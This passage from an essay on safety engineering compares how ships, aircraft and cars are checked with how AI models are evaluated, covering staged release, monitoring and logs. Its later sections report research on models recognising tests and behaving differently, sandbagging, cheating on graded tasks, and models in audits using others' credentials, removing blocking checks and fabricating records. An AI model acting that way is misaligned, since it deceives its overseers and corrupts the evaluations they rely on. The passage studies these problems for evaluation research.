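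Ports could check shippers' declared weights by weighing a small random sample of containers. On the *MSC Napoli*, 137 of about 660 dry deck containers differed from their declared weights by more than 3 tonnes. If a port had weighed 20 of the 660 at random, it would have had about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one error that large. Such a sample would show that the declarations were unreliable, but it would not correct them all, and weighing would not find containers stowed in the wrong place.

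### Restricting use

Instead of finding out what conditions a system meets, a regulator can forbid the ones it can't handle. The Coast Guard's 2006 notice told boats certified only for protected waters to stay in port in any of four conditions:

- a small craft advisory was in force;
- gusts exceeded 30 knots;
- sustained winds exceeded 18 knots;
- waves exceeded two feet.

This gave masters numbers to define "reasonable operating conditions", a phrase on their certificates that the NTSB had criticised as too vague. But the measures were voluntary, and the binding rule that followed left the numbers out. The U.S. Coast Guard argued that nobody can list every safe combination of wind, speed and waves for a given boat, that pontoon boats differ too much for one limit, and that a general limit might have unintended consequences. It also withdrew its support for the 16-knot limit its own study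 team had proposed. Masters remained responsible for the decision, with a new duty to pay special attention to the forecast. Inspection officers could still put limits on a particular boat's certificate.

A wind limit is useful if it rules out some conditions that are clearly too dangerous, although the Coast Guard is right that it cannot define everything that is safe. The 2006 list would have kept the *Lady D* at the dock, because an advisory had been in force since the previous day. A forecast alone would not have corrected the master's mistaken trust in the boat's stability. The stronger objection to a limit is that some masters might treat any wind below it as safe. Every boat in the area would also lose trips on windy days, including boats that could handle the wind, and the size of that loss is hard to estimate.

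A technical limit, unlike a written one, does not depend on someone obeying it. After the fatal Autopilot crash near Williston, the NTSB wanted cars to refuse automated steering on roads for which it was not designed. The Patriot battery at Dhahran could have had a similar limit. Its clock already counted the time since the crew had switched it on, so the software could have warned them after eight hours, or at the latest before 20 hours, when it would lose a Scud. The designers had no reason to add such a warning while they believed that nobody would run a battery for that long.

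A technical limit can enforce an assumption only if somebody has identified it first. The limit can also fail if the system measures the wrong thing, as Tesla's did when it treated a hand on the wheel as a sign of attention. And it can make a product less useful. For example, an AI company could end every conversation after 20 messages because tests have shown that safeguards can weaken over long exchanges. But this would cut off many harmless conversations, and a user in distress could start a new one, where the model might no longer have access to the earlier warning signs.

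### Repeating the test

The Coast Guard's retests of older pontoon boats are the clearest evidence that checks after approval can find false assumptions. When inspectors ordered new stability tests for some of these boats, the permitted number of people fell by between 22 and 43 per cent, according to the agency's 2006 notice. The agency blamed a mixture of unrecorded alterations, differences in construction and possibly water absorbed by wood or foam. Raising the assumed weight per person from 140 to 185 pounds cuts a boat's capacity by 24 per cent, so the boats' own weight could matter as much as that of the passengers. However, inspectors had singled these boats out for testing, and the rest of the fleet may have been in better condition.

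In 2008 the Coast Guard proposed requiring owners of all passenger vessels to verify the vessels' empty weight every ten years. Of the 42 comments on the idea, 41 opposed it, mainly because of the cost. The agency dropped the requirement, noting that no unbiased study had measured how much weight American passenger vessels gain over time. It had estimated that a survey of a vessel's empty weight would cost $2,500 to $7,500, or $250 to $750 a year if repeated once a decade. That is a significant expense for a small operator, but the lack of data was a weak reason to drop the requirement, because the surveys would have supplied it. The agency did say that it would improve its own records to track weight growth in future.

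The Coast Guard also dropped an annual check that each vessel was using the right stability information. It thought existing rules gave it enough authority because they required masters to comply with their stability limits. But a master can't tell from a certificate that the test behind it is out of date, so requiring masters to comply with the certificate doesn't replace checking it.

### Indicators that test the assumption directly

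Developers of automated vehicles can check assumptions more continuously. Under UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, they are expected to attach safety performance indicators to a safety case. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold that, if crossed, casts doubt on a particular claim. For example, if the safety case for a driverless taxi assumes that at most 1 per cent of its miles will be in heavy rain, the operator can track those miles and review the case if they exceed 1 per cent of the total.

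Carlan and colleagues (2024) applied this to AI in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*. They propose a system that links the claims in a safety case to indicators and partly automates revising the argument when a measurement changes. They demonstrate it on a safety case template for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. They want to reduce the work of updating safety cases, which people in other industries mostly do by hand and therefore rarely. They also accept that the first version of the argument has to be right, especially where a single failure could be very serious. An indicator can detect a failed assumption only if somebody wrote the assumption down and chose a measurement for it.

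An indicator of use can give a much earlier warning than a count of failures. In the earlier example with short and long uses, long uses grew from 1 per cent of the total to 20 per cent, and the failure rate rose from about 20 to 208 per million. Suppose the operator examines a random sample of 10,000 uses before and after the change:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expected long uses in the sample | 100 | 2,000 |
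| Expected failures in the sample | 0.2 | 2 |

The change in the first row is obvious. In the second, there is still about a one in eight chance that the later sample contains no failures, and one or two failures would not prove that anything had changed. Long uses are also easier to count than failures, because recognising a language model's failures may require reading each answer carefully. But counting works only for kinds of use that the operator has thought to count.

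### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a system to a small group before everyone else, which produces evidence from real use while relatively few people are exposed. Suppose a service will have ten million uses a day and begins with 1 per cent of them. If the first day's 100,000 uses produce no failures, the 3 / n rule gives an upper limit of 3 failures per 100,000 uses, or 300 a day at full scale. One day without failures therefore proves little about rare harms. A month without failures at the same level of use would lower the full-scale limit to about 10 a day.

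These figures assume that early users resemble later ones. Employees and enthusiasts, who often get a product first, probably ask for different things than later users do. Some habits also take longer to form than a trial lasts. A person may use a chatbot for recipes in the first week but rely on it for personal advice six months later, after a short trial has ended.

OpenAI's trial of its agreeable ChatGPT update in April 2025 had the right kind of users but measured their approval, which was the wrong thing to measure. The wider release exposed the problem within days, far quicker than the Coast Guard's seven years, but by then the update had reached people who had not agreed to test it.

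Limited use worked better for the long-running model that OpenAI described in July 2026. The company found the gap in its tests while the model was restricted to internal use, before the model's failures could affect outside customers.

### Logs, real conversations and privacy

A company's records may already contain evidence against an assumption, as Anthropic's did when its models reached real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic found the incidents within about a day of starting to look, but it looked only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem. From the first run, an automatic alert for any traffic to an outside address would have tested the assumption that the network was closed.

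Companies can also use records of real conversations to build better tests, as OpenAI has done for long conversations about suicide and self-harm. These records serve the same purpose as a new survey of passenger weights and have the same weakness, because last year's conversations reflect last year's use. The company has to keep updating them and compare test results with live ones. OpenAI made this comparison for GPT-5.5 Instant in 2026 and found disparities that it still had to investigate. The comparison gave the company a reason to doubt its laboratory figures, although it did not show which result was right.

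Reading conversations raises a privacy problem. One way around it is Clio, a tool Anthropic described in 2024, in which a model summarises conversations and groups similar ones so that analysts see a description of each group instead of the conversations themselves. Clio can reveal a use that nobody had thought to count, which a fixed list of indicators cannot do. However, it leaves out groups with too few people in order to protect individuals. It should therefore show common new uses, such as a general shift towards personal advice, but it may miss rare ones. Rare uses can matter, since in the example above a kind of use with a 1 per cent share caused half of all failures.

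None of these AI examples began with an indicator attached to a written safety case, so they support monitoring in general more than dynamic safety cases. Most of them are also companies' reports about themselves. The examples show that monitoring can catch a false assumption, but not how many it misses, since uncaught assumptions don't appear in any report. Outside researchers could estimate that by secretly changing the mix of requests to a test service by a known amount and recording how long the operator takes to notice.

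## How far do lessons from ships and aircraft apply to AI evaluation?

The rules of reasoning investigators drew from boats, aircraft and bridges apply to AI tests almost unchanged, but most of the calculations do not. AI use has no equivalent of passenger weight, some users try to make a model fail, and a model may recognise a test and act differently in it. Some safety work is easier with AI, because a company that runs its own model can record how people use it, repeat a test thousands of times and withdraw a faulty version in about a day.

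### What carries over

A test result holds only for the conditions it covered. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers must limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are maintenance staff, who need to be able to disable the robot before they approach it. An engineer who had shown that the robot was safe in the factory would have to redo much of the analysis for the care home. A company that moves a language model from writing code to answering patients' questions would likewise have to redo much of its safety analysis.

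Inherited approval is also weak evidence that an AI model is safe, because a new version can be unintentionally worse than the old one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that it found both models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its rules) and then adjusted what they refuse. OpenAI would have missed this if it had relied on the previous model's results.

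A lack of reported incidents may be even weaker evidence of safety for AI than for boats. People notice when a boat capsizes, but they may not notice a wrong answer or even a model entering their systems, as in the incidents Anthropic disclosed.

### Load, pace and purpose

| | Passenger boat | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Main load | People's weight, in pounds | No agreed unit |
| Effect of more load | Engineers can calculate it | Testers have to find it by experiment |
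| Pace of change in use | Decades | Months |
| Purposes | One or a few | Open-ended |
| Users' aims | Nobody wants to capsize | Some want harmful results |
| Behaviour in a test | Same as in service | May differ |
| Record of use | A head count | Logs, if the company hosts the model |
| Withdrawing a faulty version | Boat by boat | About a day if hosted, impossible after public release |

The Coast Guard could correct its rule with a single number because an extra pound per passenger adds to the load on every boat. An AI company could count conversations, messages or hours of running, but risk doesn't rise consistently with any of them. Salmani and Lewis found that models became less safe over long conversations with a user who kept pressing a harmful request. A conversation of the same length about cooking may add no danger. Risk could also rise without any more messages if people began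 asking about more dangerous subjects.

Engineers have not always known which load to measure in physical systems either. On the Millennium Bridge, the important load was the walkers' sideways push rather than their weight. Once engineers measured that push, though, they could calculate how to correct for it. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting a model's behaviour under one pattern of use from its behaviour under another.

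Slow corrections do more harm when conditions change quickly. Americans' average weight had been rising by about 0.6 pounds a year, so it rose by only another four or five pounds during the Coast Guard's seven-year delay. OpenAI, by contrast, was updating GPT-4o every few months. Lee and colleagues contrast aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification, with AI systems that developers keep retraining, combining with other models and connecting to new tools. After seven years, an assessment of such a system would describe a product that no longer existed.

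General models can be used for many purposes, and engineers already face a smaller version of this difficulty when they assess a component before anyone has decided where it will go. McDermid and colleagues describe a flat electric motor for cars, which one of them advised on. It might drive a single wheel or a whole axle, at the rear only or at the front as well, and analysing every arrangement was harder than analysing one actual design. Nobody can list all the uses of a general model, which far outnumber the motor's few arrangements, so the researchers want each application assessed separately, based on what the developer knows about how the model tends to fail.

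### Users who look for failures

A failure rate averaged over ordinary users is a poor guide to how often an attacker can make the system fail. In the earlier example with short and long uses, the system failed about 20 times in a million uses overall, but long uses failed once in 1,000. An attacker who discovers this will make only long uses and get a failure rate 50 times the average. If the attempts are independent, 1,000 of them have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. The attacker can then publish the method.

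McDermid and colleagues point out that traditional safety targets may allow one dangerous failure in a million operations, or fewer, while tests of AI models at the time showed jailbreaks succeeding in tens of per cent of attempts. Those figures are now old, and they measure different things, failures in normal operation and failures under deliberate attack. The researchers say that whether the models were acceptable depends on where people use them, a factor that the AI companies' safety frameworks largely left out.

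Physical systems also have users who break the rules, such as shippers who declare too little weight to save money. But these shippers don't want the ship to sink, and they don't look for weak points in its structure. Protecting against people who want to cause harm has traditionally been the job of security engineering. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have been separate fields, and that earlier researchers found practical difficulties in carrying the method from one to the other. The record of safety cases in aviation or rail therefore offers little guidance on deliberate misuse.

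### A system that can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested. This belief can change how the model behaves, whereas a boat leans the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. Aviation has a mild version of the problem, because people can also act differently when tested, and the pilots in Boeing's simulator presumably expected something to go wrong.

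IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains how a model's awareness that it is being tested can distort two kinds of test. In a test of dangerous abilities, a model might deliberately do badly because a high score could lead to more scrutiny, retraining or withdrawal. In a test of behaviour, it might act more honestly or cooperatively than it would in use. Either way, the developer would think the model safer than it is.

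In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked nine models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. Two human reviewers scored 0.996 on the agent transcripts, which suggests those tests were easy to spot on a close reading. All the models guessed "test" too often, so some may also treat real requests as tests.

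In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that a model's awareness of being tested could grow during training without anyone intending it. In one experimental training run meant to improve a model's abilities, the share of cases where its written reasoning mentioned a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

The same project trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to act covertly. Across 26 tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. Feakins and colleagues cite this work as an example of risk reduction in the engineering sense. But o3 also mentioned being tested more often after the training, in 4.5 per cent of tests rather than 2.3, and the researchers thought awareness of being tested probably explained part of the improvement. If both figures cover the same tests, the awareness o3 mentioned can account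 for at most 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points, though awareness it didn't mention could account for more.

The researchers also edited the models' reasoning to see whether awareness caused the good behaviour. Adding thoughts about being tested made covert actions less common. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on this work, calls the change clear but incomplete and offers several possible explanations, including that editing the visible reasoning leaves hidden awareness untouched.

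### What awareness does to a clean result

Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of its tests but suspects a test in only 10 per cent of similar real requests, and never fails when it suspects one. (These rates are invented.) Of 3,000 clean trials, only 600 are then evidence about how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. They give an upper limit of 3 / 600 for that behaviour, which covers 90 per cent of real requests. The overall limit is

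0.9 × 3 / 600 = 0.0045

or one failure in about 220 uses. A tester who ignored awareness would report one in 1,000.

Cases in which the model does not suspect a test make up 90% of real use but only 20% of the test, so the limit rises by a factor of 90 / 20 = 4.5. The same rule applied when long uses became more common. If the model recognises every test, the test contains no such cases, so the ratio has no upper limit and no number of clean trials is enough.

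### The latest measurements

Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) tested whether six models respected warnings they met while working, then compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, whereas the usual fear is that models behave better when tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the gaps as 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned a test in 57 to 84 per cent of test cases and 5 to 24 per cent of real ones.

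A model's belief about the purpose of the test mattered more than whether it noticed it was being tested. Attempts in which the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. The rate was 22.8 per cent when it guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. A model that mistakes a warning for one of these hidden instructions has a reason to ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen then varied the instructions they gave the model. Telling it only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

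This is the best evidence so far, because it includes real use and an experiment as well as correlations. But it covers only one company, six models and one main kind of behaviour, and its test cases only approximately matched real ones. It also doesn't show that awareness is harmless. A test that makes models look more dangerous than they are is still wrong, and could lead a developer to spend months fixing the wrong problem.

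A smaller experiment found that one model behaved better when told it was being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, cheated in 34 per cent of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Four days before the new model led to this test, peralice had written that models often keep cheating even when a test is obvious.

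The author calls the result very tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work on one task. It does not necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. If the result holds up, Fable 5.2's very low cheating rate on most such tasks may come partly from recognising them. The model still exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming task.

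In August 2026, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks but was no worse than the normal version elsewhere. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. In this case, an obvious test would have revealed behaviour that ordinary conversations did not produce.

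The direction of the error therefore depends on the model's training and on what it believes the tester wants, so a developer can't correct for the model's awareness of being tested by subtracting a few points from every score.

Models' awareness of being tested seems to be spreading. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from showing almost no awareness to showing nearly as much as American models in a few months. OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

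Exact comparisons between models call for caution because *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that rankings could change depending on which model had produced the examples of real use. A question that revealed one model's awareness of being tested could work little better than chance on another. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that models may also act on this awareness without stating it, so anyone who reads only their output would miss it.

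### Attempts to correct for it

Developers can make tests more realistic, but models may still recognize them. Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. However, OpenAI has found that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models can look artificial to the next. Models can also recognize a simulation based on real conversations if its tools return inconsistent answers. Realism may also be the wrong target, since *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario looked.

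Researchers can also alter the model instead of the test. They can look for a pattern linked to tests in the model's activations, the internal numbers it produces as it processes text, and suppress that pattern. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which this reduced the effect and moved answers closer to those in real use. The experiment is useful, but the altered model is not exactly the one people will use, so applying the result to the normal model is a form of inherited approval.

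Neither method has solved the problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also notes that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Anthropic says it will keep several separate lines of argument for safety instead of relying on behavioural tests alone. It concedes in its 2026 Risk Report that models may be better than researchers believe at recognising tests and understanding how the company monitors them.

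OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise combines fixed tests with monitoring of training and use, and with audits that search for failures. The audits use AI agents with a large computing budget. Infobae reports that the audits have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. Such an audit can show that a failure exists, but not how often ordinary users will encounter it.

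### What is easier with AI

AI companies can use logs to check directly whether a test resembles real use. Hsu and Arnesen could make their comparison only because OpenAI had records of real programming sessions. The Coast Guard had no records of what passengers weighed on ordinary trips.

Companies can also recreate the situation in which a system failed. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had replayed a small set of internal situations in which a model had misbehaved, using a new monitoring system. The monitor caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged what it missed to be of low severity. By contrast, investigators could not send the *Lady D* back into the storm with a lighter load, so they had to simulate it. However, a replay tests only known failures, and repeating long tasks can be expensive, which was one reason peralice tried the added line on a single environment.

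Unlike the *Lady D* and its supposed sister vessels, all copies of a model are identical, so a test of one copy applies to every other copy with the same settings and tools. But the copies also share every fault, as the two inertial units on the Ariane 5 did. McDermid and colleagues see the same danger in using one AI system to check another, because two models trained on the same data are likely to have similar weaknesses.

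A developer can withdraw an AI model very quickly, but only while it runs the model on its own computers. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, while the Coast Guard took years to replace its assumed passenger weight. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with a copy can keep using the model and remove its safeguards. The developer can no longer withdraw those copies or see logs of their use. An assessment of a model with public weights should therefore be more cautious, because it has to hold for uses and modifications the developer will never see.

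### Does safety engineering transfer?

Habli and colleagues at the University of York think established safety methods transfer well to AI if developers apply them throughout a system's life. They argue that norms such as identifying hazards and matching controls to the risk remain relevant, and that AI's complexity calls for more rigour. They also object to treating danger as a property of the model alone. A model's information about pathogens can lead to an outbreak only if a person intends harm and has the means to act on it, and society has a chance to intervene at each of these points.

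Feakins and colleagues recommend the British principle of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires the person responsible to keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This gives developers a practical stopping point, but it works less well for the extreme harms that worry many AI researchers. If a failure could end civilisation, almost no cost would be disproportionate, and the decision to stop depends on a tiny probability that nobody can estimate.

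They also concede that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may work poorly on AI. Formal methods, in which engineers prove mathematically that software meets its specification, have been hard to apply even to much simpler programs. So they mainly defend the process of finding hazards, reducing them and recording what remains.

Some AI safety researchers think the comparison with aircraft is misleading. An aircraft has many parts that engineers understand and can test, so they mainly need to know whether the failure rate is low enough in realistic conditions. An AI system may be a fairly simple program around one component that nobody understands well and that might work against its operators. On this view, guarding against a disloyal employee is a better model than aircraft certification. Others reply that this describes only the current state of knowledge, and that if alignment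 research could show that a model has no hidden aims, engineers could go back to treating it as a component that sometimes fails.

Lee and colleagues take a position in between. They accept that older safety cases already deal with probabilities, human operators and gradual change. They keep the structure of claims, arguments and evidence but reject arguments based on the design alone.

The adversarial objection seems strongest for models that might deceive their testers, and weak for most of the failures described so far. Neither the sycophantic ChatGPT update nor the open test network involved scheming, and asking ordinary questions about users and equipment would have helped with both.

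Part of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk is acceptable and who should decide. Much of the rest is empirical:

- Other developers could repeat Hsu and Arnesen's comparison for more models and more kinds of behaviour, to find out how often tests mislead and in which direction. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a start on this, a six-week project in which outside staff examine how well the company's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour.
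- Companies could publish the share of each kind of use every month. If the shares turn out to be stable, an annual reassessment may be enough.
- Two teams could assess the same AI product before release, one by analysing hazards in its intended setting and the other by testing the model's general abilities. The incidents of the following year would show which team had foreseen more of them.
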